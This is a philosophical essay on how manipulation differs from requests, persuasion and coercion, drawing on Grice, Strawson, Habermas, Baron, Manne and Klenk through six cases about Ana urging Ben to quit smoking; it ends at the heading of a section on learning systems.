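# When influence becomes manipulation: intention, disclosure, consent and detailed models of a person's mind

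## The question, the terms and six cases

Manipulation is a way of getting people to think, feel or do something, and philosophers usually distinguish it from both honest persuasion and force. To say that a man manipulated his sister is normally to criticise him, even if the speaker could not say exactly what he did wrong. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied ordinary manipulation for its own sake. It came up mostly in medical ethics, because a patient whom a doctor has manipulated into an operation does not seem to have given valid consent. One of the earliest long treatments is in a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. Advertising, political campaigns and, lately, software that adjusts itself to its users have since widened the debate. Robert Noggle surveys it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018,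 revised March 2026).

Someone who says "please close the window" is choosing words to get another person to do something, and so is a manipulator. Yet hardly anyone thinks the polite request is manipulative. So what separates the two?

The answer is hard to guess from the tactics that people call manipulation. In Noggle's running example, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing while she plans another. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and is unwilling to use force. He might charm her, or exaggerate the advantages of his plan. He might make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. He might warn her that her friends will despise her, threaten to sulk, or nag. Exaggeration misleads Tonya about the facts, but nagging need not mislead her, and she can see it happening. The circumstances can matter too, since making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulation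 if her plan is seriously immoral.

### Persuasion, coercion, pressure and autonomy

Influence here means trying to change what another person thinks, feels or does. The influencer is the one who tries, and the target is the other person.

Rational persuasion and coercion are useful comparisons because people rarely mistake either for manipulation. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, illustrates them with two men who both want money from a woman named Valerie. Rick works for a charity and gives her what he takes to be the moral reasons for helping people in need. This is rational persuasion, influence that works by offering the target reasons to weigh. Valerie can examine what Rick tells her and refuse if she finds it weak. Cody threatens to kill her unless she gives him her money. This is coercion, influence by force or by threats that nobody could reasonably expect the target to resist. Neither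 man conceals anything that matters, so Valerie knows what each of them wants and how he means to get it.

Most recent accounts of coercion descend from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his analysis with six conditions, all of them required, and Cody meets them all if Valerie pays up. He (1) aims to stop her from keeping her money and (2) tells her something, namely (3) that if she keeps the money he will do something that makes keeping it worse for her than handing it over. She (4) finds this credible, (5) does not keep the money, and (6) gives it up partly to avoid what he has threatened. These conditions cover threats but not brute force, such as dragging a man from a room. An older tradition going back to Aquinas also treated brute force as coercion, as does the definition above. The entry does not count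 mere disapproval, emotional manipulation or wheedling as coercion, though everyday speech sometimes does.

Below, "pressure" means giving refusal unwelcome consequences or making it tiring, without going as far as coercion. (Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, uses the word differently, calling the whole line of thought after Nozick the "pressure" approach because it treats coercion itself as pressing on someone's will through threats.) Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that incentives become coercive when they are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person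 to resist them, and the incentive in this case is much weaker than that.

Joel Feinberg arranged techniques of influence on a single spectrum of force, running from compulsion through coercion, coercive pressure, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. The spectrum is useful for comparing a nag with a robber, but less useful for placing a liar, who may use no force at all. Sapir Handelman's account therefore points towards something like a second scale, from rational persuasion to outright lying.

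Much of the worry about manipulation is about autonomy, which is governing one's own choices by one's own judgement and values. Coercion interferes with autonomy by taking options away. Once Cody has made his threat, Valerie can no longer keep both her money and her life. Joseph Raz thought that manipulation leaves a person's options unchanged but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". On that view, someone could lose some of her autonomy without losing any options.

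Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much here. Buss argues that the target of manipulation still makes her own choice, and that an autonomous person would not rationally reject all such influence, since it is so common in the cultivation of romantic love. One reply is that a person with false beliefs may keep her values and powers of reasoning intact and still be less able to reach the ends she has chosen, which looks like a loss of autonomy of some sort. How well this reply works depends on how broadly autonomy is defined. If it is only the ability to make choices, Buss is surely right that most manipulation leaves it intact.

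### Two questions about manipulation

Noggle separates the question of which influences are manipulative (identification) from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong (evaluation). A woman might be sure that her brother manipulated their father into seeing a doctor and still think her brother was right to do it.

Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, as one might define murder as wrongful homicide, even though that would settle both questions at once. Allen Wood objected that a moral argument should point to facts about what happened that give us reason to condemn it, and a word whose definition already includes the condemnation cannot supply those facts. The two questions do constrain each other, however. Suppose that manipulation is every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and that it is always wrong, whatever the stakes. Then dressing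 up for a job interview is wrong, because a good suit on one morning gives the interviewer almost no reason to believe anything about the candidate's habits. Anyone who reaches that result needs a narrower definition of manipulation or a less severe moral judgment of it.

The claim that manipulation is wrong can be absolute, pro tanto or prima facie. Imagine that Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and that Irving, an interrogator, tricks her into revealing where it is before it explodes. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, Irving acted wrongly regardless of the lives he saved, a position about as hard to accept as Kant's notorious view that lying is always wrong. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, it always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. The lives saved outweigh it here, but Irving should still have preferred a decent method if one had been available that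 would have worked as well. If manipulation is only prima facie wrong, there is a presumption against it that circumstances can cancel altogether. The bomb cancels it here, so nothing counts against tricking Tonya, and Irving has no moral reason to look for a more decent method.

Authors use the terms differently. Todd calls manipulation prima facie wrong if it is permissible only with an excuse or a justification, and uses "ultima facie" for wrongness that no excuse or justification could remove.

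Marcia Baron defends a combination of the two milder views, which fits ordinary judgement better than any single view does. There is a presumption against manipulation, but some settings cancel it. A footballer who tricks a defender into going the wrong way, for example, has done nothing even slightly wrong. Where the presumption holds, manipulation is pro tanto wrong. In Noggle's example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Most people would probably say that the friend acted rightly on balance, but that some other way of helping her would have been better.

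### Ana and Ben

Small changes of detail can reverse a judgement about manipulation, and changing a few at a time is a good way to find out which ones matter. Barnhill does this with pairs of similar stories in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. In one story, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father, whose real objection is the expense, tells her all weekend that she will make her parents sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In the other, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father tells her all weekend that it was wrong and that she should return it, until she feels so guilty that she does. Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation, although in both stories the father makes Janice feel guilty until she does what he wants.

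Barnhill draws a similar line between baking cookies before an open house, so that the smell makes buyers keener on the property, and putting fresh cookies in a bakery's window to attract customers. In her view, a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine has manipulated him, while flirtatiously asking someone on a date need not be manipulative. These are one philosopher's intuitions, and she grants that further details could make the request for a date manipulative. The pairs are useful even to readers who disagree with her, because any difference between the two cases in a pair might matter to whether influence is manipulative.

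The following cases also vary the method while keeping the people and the purpose the same. In each one, Ana wants Ben to stop smoking.

1. Ana asks Ben to stop.
2. Ben hires Ana as a coach and agrees to her methods.
3. Ana coaches Ben while a maker of nicotine gum secretly pays her.
4. Ana poses as a doctor.
5. Ana nags Ben until he gives in.
6. Ana runs thousands of truthful phrasings of her request through a near-exact model of Ben, and sends him the one that will work.

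Every case is set up so that stopping is good for Ben. Any difference between the cases therefore has to come from how Ana influences him. Manipulation often harms its target, and the harm makes it worse, but few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when and because it does harm. If that view were right, there would be no reason to object to manipulating people for their own good, and people often do object to it.

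John Stuart Mill thought that people may not compel a man to do something merely because it would be better for him, but that they may remonstrate with him, reason with him, persuade him or entreat him. Mill plainly allows asking. Nothing Ana does is compulsion, since Ben can still say no even when she nags him. But much of what she does falls between entreaty and compulsion, and Mill's passage gives little guidance on such cases.

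The coaching in case 3 may be identical, session by session, to the coaching in case 2, but case 3 has a hidden extra, meaning an undisclosed purpose or effect added to an influence that the target did agree to. Case 4 involves false pretences, meaning a false account of who the influencer is, what is happening or why. Ana's medical advice might be sound, but she is still not a doctor. Case 5 involves no secret or falsehood, since Ben knows who is nagging him, what she wants and why she keeps at it.

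In case 6, Ana has a full model of Ben, one that predicts almost exactly how he would respond to any message she could send. She sends him a modelled request, which is a true and polite request whose wording she chose because the model predicted that it would succeed. A simple request seems fine, whereas using a complete model of someone's mind to phrase one seems to cross a line. But Ana could have hit on the same wording by luck in case 1, so if the two cases differ morally, the difference cannot lie in the words.

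Todd suspects that we hesitate to call some influences manipulative, such as wearing cologne on a date, partly because they do not rely on special knowledge of the target's situation or psychology. This is a reason to take the worry about case 6 seriously, since that case relies almost entirely on such knowledge. But Todd's suggestion is about ordinary tactics that lack special knowledge, and it does not follow that having it is enough to make a truthful request manipulative.

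Five tests bear on the cases, and they apply in this order:

1. What did Ana intend, and does manipulation require an intention at all?
2. What did she hide from Ben about herself, her methods or her purposes?
3. What did Ben agree to?
4. How did the influence work on his judgement?
5. How exactly could Ana predict what he would do?

Case 6 raises the separate question of whether it is wrong to choose words using a full model of a person's mind, even when every word is true.

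## Is intending an effect enough? Requests compared with manipulation

The simplest definition based on intention is that A manipulates B if A acts intending to produce an effect in B. A similar definition came up in an online argument about whether a chaperone, a molecule that helps a protein fold into its proper shape, manipulates the protein. One person suggested that it does. The other disagreed because he thought that manipulating means having a specific outcome in mind and exerting power on a system to move it there, and a chaperone has nothing in mind. A therapist can likewise avoid manipulating a client by letting the client's own self-regulation determine how he changes, instead of working towards an outcome that the therapist prefers. The first person replied that all human communication has intent behind it. If so, everyone who speaks is a manipulator, and telling people not to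 manipulate just means telling them to cause only changes that we approve of.

The reply is a good objection to the definition. Someone who says "Please close the window" intends an outcome as specific as any a therapist might have in mind. The phrase "exert power" doesn't help much. If it covers every way of making something happen, it covers the request, and if it refers to some special sort of power, that sort of power still needs to be defined. All of Ana's cases also meet the definition, because in each she acts to get Ben to stop smoking, so anyone who relied on it would have to put asking him in the same class as posing as a doctor.

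A definition this wide may well suit a biologist, but it is too wide for deciding whether Ben has a complaint against Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions papers in which the evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues use "manipulation" roughly as a synonym for influence. Todd imagines neuroscientists who steer a man's behaviour through a chip in his brain. Todd thinks they manipulate the man as an engineer manipulates the controls of a machine, but are not being manipulative in the way that a scheming friend is.

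Decent influence and manipulation can differ in more than whether we approve of them. Someone may want the person she is influencing to see what she is trying to do, or she may be counting on him not to see it. The philosopher Paul Grice worked out this difference while studying what it is to mean something.

### Telling someone, and merely getting them to think it

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, contrasts two uses of the word "mean". Spots can mean measles only if the patient has measles, but three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken. Grice wanted to explain the second kind of meaning. On the obvious first attempt, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, a speaker means something when she intends to produce an effect in the person she addresses. This is almost exactly the simple definition of manipulation.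 If both definitions were right, meaning something and manipulating somebody would be the same activity.

Grice's first counterexample is a case of trickery. A man leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will believe B is the murderer. He intends to produce a belief, but he hasn't told the detective anything, and the handkerchief does not mean that B did it. He also doesn't intend the detective to recognise what he is up to, since that would ruin the plan.

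Intending the other person to recognize the intention is still not enough. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt intends her to recognize that intention, but the head alone is enough to convince her. Grice makes the same point with another example, in which someone shows a man a photograph of another man being too familiar with his wife, or draws him a picture of the scene. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he had found it by accident, but the drawing would do so only if he thought the person who drew it was trying to tell him something and not just doodling.

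Grice concluded that meaning something is, roughly, intending to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. This is an open intention, one that the influencer wants the target to recognise and that works partly because the target does. The account can sound too elaborate for everyday talk, but Grice denied that he was filling our conversations with complicated psychological events. Other philosophers reject the theory, and Millikan (2021) mentions in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts* that she has objected to the whole of it elsewhere. But the comparison with manipulation only needs open intentions to describe how one person gets another to do something, and someone can accept that description while doubting that open intentions explain what words mean.

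### How a request gets someone to act

Grice extended his account from getting people to believe things to getting them to do things. Suppose a host wants a greedy visitor to leave. He could throw a pound note out of the window or point to the door. The pound note will work even if the visitor doesn't realise why the host threw it, but pointing works only if the visitor realises that the host wants him to leave. Similarly, a policeman can stop a car by standing in front of it or by waving.

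Asking is like pointing and waving. John Searle classed requests as directives, which are attempts by a speaker to get a hearer to do something. That alone would not distinguish a request from the pound note, since throwing money out of the window is also an attempt to get someone to do something. The difference is in how the attempt is supposed to succeed. When Ana asks Ben to stop smoking in case 1,

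1. she intends Ben to stop;
2. she intends him to recognise that she intends this; and
3. she intends this recognition to be at least part of his reason for stopping.

If a woman threw a man's cigarettes in the river instead of asking him to stop smoking, she would still intend him to stop, but her plan would not depend on his recognising anything.

The hearer's recognition of the speaker's intention has to be a reason for the hearer to respond, not merely a cause of the response. Grice imagined a man who, once told that a special grunt is a signal for him to blush, blushes whenever he recognises the grunt. The grunter intends the man to blush, and the man's recognition of that intention makes him do so. Grice would still not say that the grunt meant anything, because the man can't control his blushing. Ben, by contrast, can recognise what Ana wants and go on smoking.

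A speaker can also appeal openly to feelings. Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, points out that "Don't go" might be a request, an order or an entreaty. Someone who entreats wants the hearer to recognise both what she wants and how much she cares, usually because she hopes this will make him more likely to stay. If Ana cries while asking Ben to stop smoking, her tears may be part of what she is openly telling him, but if she is faking them, she needs him not to notice that they are fake.

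But why should Ana's wanting Ben to stop smoking give him any reason to stop? In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, Enoch distinguishes three ways of giving someone a reason. Ana could point out what smoking is doing to Ben's lungs, which would draw his attention to a reason he already had. A shop could raise the price of cigarettes, which would trigger a reason Ben already had to save money (Enoch's own example is the price of milk). Or Ana could ask Ben to stop. Enoch describes asking a colleague to read the draft of a mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't interest her. She had no reason to read it until he gave her one by asking.

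Enoch treats a request as a special sort of trigger. It was already true that the colleague would have a reason to read the draft if he asked her (a stranger's request might have given her none), and by asking he makes the condition true. So he doesn't create a reason out of nothing by wanting there to be one, though it can look that way. He also considers the idea that her having a reason consists only in his having asked, much as some theologians think that having an obligation consists in God's having commanded something, but he finds this too hard to believe about his own requests.

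The speaker's intentions make this trigger special. *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests* (Lewis, 2018) quotes the three conditions from Enoch's *Giving Practical Reasons*, which closely resemble Grice's. The speaker intends to give the hearer a reason and communicates this, intends the hearer to recognise the intention, and intends the reason to depend "in an appropriate way" on that recognition. By contrast, a grocer who raises the price of milk need not care whether her customers recognise any intention.

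The word "appropriate" matters in a case of Enoch's that *How Requests Create Reasons* discusses, in which someone grants a request because an onlooker will think highly of him for it. The request created his reason, but that reason depends on the onlooker's esteem and not directly on the requester's will.

Some philosophers deny that requests create reasons. Weltman, in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, argues that a request only reveals information that bears on what the hearer should do, and that this view is simpler and handles insincere requests better. An example from Lewis seems to count against it. Sioned is running for office and wants her friend Ffion to manage the campaign. Ffion already knows this but has not offered. When Sioned finally asks, Ffion learns nothing new about what her friend wants, yet the request makes a difference. (Perhaps Ffion does learn something, such as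 that Sioned now wants her help enough to ask despite her pride.) The dispute matters little to the comparison with manipulation, because on either view the request works through Ben's understanding of what Ana wants.

Lewis also holds that a request gives a reason without creating an obligation. In another of his examples, Bronwen, a bus mechanic, politely asks her apprentice Mair to change the oil in a bus. Mair would be making quite a bad mistake if she thought she could choose not to. By Lewis's definition, Bronwen has given a command, however kindly she put it. Ana's request in case 1 is a real request only if she would have no right to be angry with Ben for refusing.

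### Open at one level and hidden at the next

Strawson described, in abstract terms, a situation in which someone has all three of Grice's intentions but is not really telling anybody anything. Suppose Ana wants Ben to believe that their landlord will soon inspect the building for cigarette smoke. She types a fake notice from the landlord and leaves it on the kitchen table while Ben watches from the hall. She knows that he is watching, but he doesn't know that she knows. Ben saw her put the notice there, so it doesn't fool him, but he concludes that she wants him to believe there will be an inspection. He trusts that she wouldn't want him to believe this unless she knew it was true, so he believes it. Ana expected him to reason this way.

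Ana intends Ben to believe in the inspection, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it because he recognises her intention. Yet Ben would not say that Ana had told him about the inspection. He thinks he has caught her trying to make him believe in it, and he hasn't realised that she wanted him to catch her.

Strawson concluded that real communication needs a fourth intention. Ana must also intend Ben to recognise that she intends him to recognise what she wants. She meets this condition without trying when she asks him to stop smoking, because her plan doesn't require him to be mistaken about how he learned what she wants.

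Strawson admitted that he had no proof that four intentions were enough. Someone might invent a plot in which the fourth intention is open and a fifth is hidden, and the series has no obvious end. So he also described what these intentions have in common, which he called "essential avowability". A speaker who wants to communicate can declare them and has a motive to, because she fails if the hearer does not grasp them. In practice, it's easier to look for a part of the plan that works only if the target does not know about it than to count levels of intention. In the inspection plot, that part is Ana's knowledge that Ben is watching.

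Showing off and insinuating fail this requirement in different ways. People who show off want admiration, and an audience that notices the attempt may be disgusted instead. Strawson, crediting B. F. McGuinness, allows that a man might try to impress people by his sheer effrontery and want them to see that he is trying, but then the man is inviting them to be impressed. Someone who insinuates something wants the audience to suspect the intention but never be sure of it.

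Honest speakers often have further purposes they don't declare. A host who remarks that the last bus leaves at eleven may hope his guest will catch it. For this to work, the guest has to believe him about the bus but doesn't have to recognise the hope. Grice and Strawson both treat such further effects as separate from what the speaker is communicating. A warning is different, as Strawson notes, because the speaker wants the hearer to recognise that he is supposed to be on his guard. If every undeclared purpose made a remark manipulative, much ordinary tact would be manipulation.

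### Communicative and strategic action

Jürgen Habermas drew a related contrast about social life in general in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding, and each lets the others challenge whether what he says is true, appropriate to say, and sincere. In strategic action, someone tries to get others to behave in a way that suits his own ends. He may do this openly, as Cody does when he demands Valerie's money, or he may conceal it by letting the others believe that everyone is trying to reach an understanding. Habermas calls this concealment manipulation when it is deliberate.

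This fits case 4 well. Ana may believe all the advice she gives while posing as a doctor, and Ben can question any of it. But he doesn't know he should question her right to speak as a doctor, and she relies on his not knowing. She is concealing the kind of conversation they are having, more than any particular fact about smoking.

Case 1 is harder to describe in Habermas's terms because Ana, like most people who ask for things, wants to succeed as well as to be understood. It would be odd to count her request as strategic merely because she badly wants Ben to agree, since someone can care a great deal about the result and still leave the decision to the other person.

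### Is manipulation influence by a hidden intention?

A better definition than the one about intending an effect may be that A manipulates B if A influences B through an intention that A does not mean B to recognise. Whether people can manipulate without such an intention is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two similar recent proposals. Radim Belohrad (2019) holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield (2020) holds that manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable, which makes manipulation similar to insinuation.

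The words "does not mean B to recognise" are ambiguous. They could mean that A has no wish for B to recognise the intention, or that A wants B not to recognise it. A policeman who stands in front of a car may not care whether the driver recognises his intention, and a woman who salts an icy path so that her neighbours will use it may not care whether they recognise hers. Both would be manipulators on the first reading. The definition is more plausible if A must want B not to recognise the intention, or at least rely on B not recognising it.

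Understood this way, the definition classifies cases 1 and 4 correctly. In case 1, Ana has no intention that she needs to hide from Ben. In case 4, Ben can see that the "doctor" wants him to stop smoking, and Ana means him to see it, just as in case 1. But she hides her intention that he trust her because he wrongly takes her for a doctor. As in the inspection plot, the plan depends on a hidden intention as well as an open one. Someone who considered only Ana's ultimate aim would find nothing concealed and would wrongly conclude that she hadn't manipulated him.

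The definition does not clearly settle case 6. Ana can make her modelled request with all four of the intentions that Strawson requires. It can still be a request even though she is almost certain that Ben will agree. Grice excluded only speakers who think the effect is bound to follow whether or not the hearer recognises their intention, and Ana may expect Ben to agree because he recognises hers. But if the wording affected Ben as the grunt affects the man who blushes, his recognition of what she wants would be a cause of his stopping and not a reason for it. Ana's intentions alone do not settle whether the words affect him in this way.

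The definition also seems to count too much as manipulation. Todd borrows an example from Joel Rudinow in which drivers ask a man at a fork in the road how to get to Pinsk, and he deliberately sends them to Minsk, possibly because he earns a dollar for each one who arrives there. He hides his intention completely, but Todd doubts that this is manipulation. Rudinow argued that the man takes advantage of a goal the travellers already had, whereas a manipulator tries to change people's goals. Todd replies with a version in which the man says that a terrible accident has closed the road to Pinsk and that they had better go to Minsk. This lie changes their goal, but they would still probably feel duped rather than manipulated. Not everyone will share this intuition, and the difference between the two is small. But people who show off also hide what they are trying to do, and hardly anyone would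 call all of them manipulators.

Case 5 raises the opposite problem. Ben knows that Ana is nagging him and what she wants him to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar examples of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and of adolescents who press a friend to smoke. People commonly call such tactics manipulative, even though everyone involved knows the intention. Whitfield argues that a manipulator needs only to be able to deny his intentions plausibly. But a teenager who denied wanting the phone would convince nobody, and it's hard to see how being able to deny it would make the nagging work better.

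Someone who wants to keep the definition could argue that Ana secretly intends Ben to give in because he is tired, not because he agrees with her. But Ben knows this too, and may well say so to her face. A better reply is to follow Habermas and classify nagging as open strategic action, which can be objectionable without being manipulation. This has some plausibility, since Ben himself might say that Ana had worn him down, not that she had manipulated him. But it excludes some of what people ordinarily call manipulation, and whatever is wrong with nagging then needs another explanation.

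Someone can be open about the effect they intend and still treat a person badly. Grice mentions cutting someone in the street (pointedly ignoring an acquaintance), which hurts the other person only because he recognises that he is supposed to be hurt. Cody, too, wants Valerie to recognise that he intends to give her a reason to hand over her money. He seems to meet Enoch's conditions, unless he fails the requirement that the dependence be "appropriate". In that case, we would need to know which ways of depending on a recognised intention are appropriate.

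Nagging raises a milder form of the same difficulty. When Ana asks Ben for the twentieth time, he still responds to his knowledge of what she wants, but mainly because he knows she will not stop asking until he gives in. She has hidden nothing from him, but she has made it tiring to refuse, so the answer is no longer quite up to him in the way Lewis thinks a request requires.

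## Can someone manipulate without intending to?

A woman may get her way by sulking without realizing it. Her relatives may acknowledge this and still call her manipulative. If manipulation requires a hidden intention, they are either misusing the word or assuming she has an intention that she hides even from herself.

Part of the difficulty is that there are several things she could intend. Suppose Ana sighs whenever Ben lights a cigarette.

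1. She may intend the effect, which is that Ben stops smoking.
2. She may intend the means, which is that her sighs make him feel guilty and the guilt makes him stop.
3. She may intend Ben to go wrong, for instance by feeling guiltier than he has reason to feel.
4. She may be aware of all these intentions, or of some, or of none.

Suppose Ana sighs and Ben takes it as a reproach. Hardly anyone would call her manipulative if she sighed only because she was tired, but almost everyone would if she meant him to take it that way and knew that she did. People disagree about the cases in between.

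Some philosophers think manipulation requires intending to lead the target into a mistake. On an early account of Noggle's, for example, a manipulator tries to make the target's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. But people who get their way through guilt often think the guilt is deserved. In a version of Barnhill's story about Janice and her holiday, her father thinks New York is dangerous and that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. He intends to make her feel guilty so that she cancels, but by his own standards he isn't leading her into a mistake. Barnhill still counts this as manipulation.

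### Recklessness and unnoticed motives

Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that a person can manipulate someone without intending to lead them astray. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that it is enough to aim at getting the other person to do what one wants while being reckless about how one does it. Suppose Ana wants Ben to quit smoking, so she tells him every frightening story about smokers she can find, without checking whether any of them is true. She doesn't want him to believe anything false, but she would tell him the stories whether or not they were true. On Baron's view, that recklessness can make her a manipulator.

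Baron adds that the influencer need not be aware of her aim. This makes "recklessness" a slightly awkward word, since criminal lawyers usually call someone reckless only if he knows of the risk he is taking, and negligent if he should have noticed it but did not. Someone who doesn't realise that she is trying to get her way can hardly be weighing the risks of her method. Baron's view therefore seems to cover the sulking relative, who could not say what she is doing if asked, as well as Ana, who could explain why she tells her frightening stories.

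The philosopher Kate Manne describes a case of the second sort. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who, she thinks, pay her too little attention, and the gifts make them feel guilty. As Manne tells it, the giving looks like a manipulative attempt to produce this guilt, although Joan doesn't consciously intend to produce it. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

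An earlier workshop paper of Manne's, *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, suggests that Joan does intend to manipulate but is unaware of her intention. In a footnote, Manne treats it as a fairly innocuous assumption that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, because she thinks people can do something intentionally without doing it in an entirely deliberate or self-transparent way. On this reading, Joan's case shows that manipulators can be unaware of their intentions, but not that they can manipulate without any.

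The difference has some practical use, because a hidden motive usually leaves traces. If Joan would be content with relatives who thanked her cheerfully and felt no guilt, the guilt was probably a by-product of her generosity and she has not manipulated anyone. If she would be disappointed without knowing why, or would buy something even more expensive next time, she was probably after the guilt. Her relatives may never find out which is true, but the same problem of evidence arises with conscious motives.

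In an online argument about whether people can manipulate without knowing it, one person imagined changing others' behaviour without their awareness or consent on two different days, knowing on only one of them that this was manipulation. It troubled him that he should approve of the behaviour only while he failed to notice what it was. The other person replied that manipulating is like lying, congratulating or taking a vow, which nobody does without knowing it. That comparison is doubtful, because people flatter one another without noticing, and manipulating seems at least as much like flattering as like taking a vow. But the first person's argument doesn't settle the matter either, since someone can object to what he did on the day he was unaware without calling it manipulation.

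### Children and people who manipulate by habit

A small child who has learned that crying in a shop gets him sweets may cry whenever he sees sweets, without any theory of how his mother's embarrassment affects her judgement. Adults can manipulate just as unreflectively. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, described the manipulative behaviour of some patients with personality disorders as consistent, frequent and integral to how they deal with other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that youth or illness may make such behaviour less blameworthy, but finds it counterintuitive to say that children and these patients cannot manipulate anyone.

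Clinicians do not all agree. Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed a leading treatment for borderline personality disorder, held that others often misread these patients as manipulative, when much of what they do expresses intense pain and is not deliberate enough to be manipulation. Her claim is partly about why these patients act as they do and partly about what the word "manipulation" means. A patient who hurts himself out of despair, and would have done so with nobody watching, resembles Ana when she sighs from tiredness. Baron and Manne would presumably agree with Linehan about him. They would disagree with her only about a patient who hurts himself to keep someone from leaving but has never admitted this to himself.

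Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can extend Linehan's reply to all these cases and say that what Joan and the child do merely resembles manipulation. Nothing in the stories rules this out. But the child does intend something, because he cries in order to get sweets. He lacks only the intention that his mother should go wrong and an understanding of why crying works. The reply therefore works for his case only if manipulation requires one of those, and Janice's father lacks that intention too. It's also unclear what difference the reply makes to the people affected, since Joan's relatives feel guilty and change their plans whether or not she knows why she shops as she does.

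Baron suggested in 2003 that manipulativeness is a vice of excess, in Aristotle's sense, in how far and by what means a person tries to influence what others do. The opposite vice is doing too little, as when someone won't offer helpful advice or lets a drunken guest drive home. This could explain habitual manipulation, because people can have a vice without ever planning to exercise it, just as a stingy man needs no policy of stinginess. But not every excess of this kind is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who keeps offering good arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made clear that she doesn't want to hear them. He is a nuisance and tries too hard to influence her, but he doesn't seem to be manipulating her.

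### Manipulation as carelessness about reasons

Perhaps what all these people share is something they fail to do. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, defines manipulative action by two conditions:

1. the influencer aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by some method; and
2. the influencer disregards whether that method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

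A person can manipulate someone without wanting him to go wrong and without being conscious of disregarding anything. It is enough that she would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons to him. She may care very much whether Ben has good reasons to stop smoking, as parents care whether their children have good reasons to go to bed, but she still manipulates him unless she chose her method because it would help him see those reasons.

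Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. Unlike a liar, a bullshitter does not have to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. Similarly, Klenk's manipulator does not have to work out what good judgement would be and steer the target away from it. Klenk's example is a school cafeteria manager who wants pupils to eat well and puts the healthy food where they are most likely to take it. If they choose salad only because it was in front of them, the manager accepts that as a side effect.

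Klenk's idea of "revealing reasons" includes anything that makes a person more likely to respond to the reasons he has. An argument can do this, and so can a picture or a display of emotion. If Ana cries because she is afraid for Ben and hopes he will understand how much his health matters to her, she is showing him a reason.

Klenk's account does well with the nagging in case 5, where no intention is hidden. On this account, Ana manipulates Ben because she would nag just as hard if nagging did nothing to help him see why he should stop. The account also covers Joan, the child in the shop and Janice's father without requiring that any of them intend someone to go wrong.

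Klenk's definition also covers harmless acts. Suppose a woman wants her guests to dance, so she puts on the song that always gets people dancing. She hasn't considered whether the song reveals any reason to dance, and would have played it regardless. She is careless in Klenk's sense, so she manipulates her guests. So does a man who shouts "Stop!" at a stranger about to step in front of a bus, if he would have shouted whatever worked. Most people would find it odd to call either one a manipulator, and odder still to think that the stranger had any complaint.

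Klenk accepts that, by his definition, a great many people who sell things are manipulators. He denies that "manipulation" is a term of criticism. Whether a manipulative act is wrong depends on whether the situation calls for persuasion instead. Lovers may manipulate each other blamelessly. Parents may manipulate a two-year-old, but they have less excuse as the child becomes able to follow reasons.

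This is consistent, and the remark about growing children is a good one. But it doesn't give much help to someone in Ben's position, who wants to know whether he has been wronged. If the woman with the song and the woman who nags are both manipulators, he needs to know which situations call for revealing reasons, and the definition doesn't specify them. Someone who uses "manipulation" as a criticism would do better to treat carelessness about reasons as one sign of it, and also to ask how the carelessness affected the target's judgement or his freedom to refuse.

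The account also depends on what the influencer would have done in other circumstances, which can be hard to establish. Klenk says that a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine need not be manipulating anyone, even if he cares nothing for the aims of the people who read it, but that a politician who wins office with good arguments for protecting the environment, when she doesn't care about the environment, is manipulating her voters. If the marketer would have replaced his list with a photograph of a smiling family had that sold more medicine, he is as careless as the politician, and nobody could tell this from the poster. Similarly, Ana's modelled request in case 6 escapes Klenk's definition only if she would have rejected any wording that worked without helping Ben to see a reason.

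In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk adds that a method that does not in fact reveal reasons is manipulative, whatever the influencer intended. This seems a mistake. A doctor might choose a diagram because she thinks it will help her patient understand an operation, but the diagram might only confuse him into agreeing. She has explained the operation badly, but it would be strange to group her with the nag and the politician. The definition in *(Online) Manipulation* considers only what the influencer disregards, so it does not count her as manipulative.

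### Systems that learn what works

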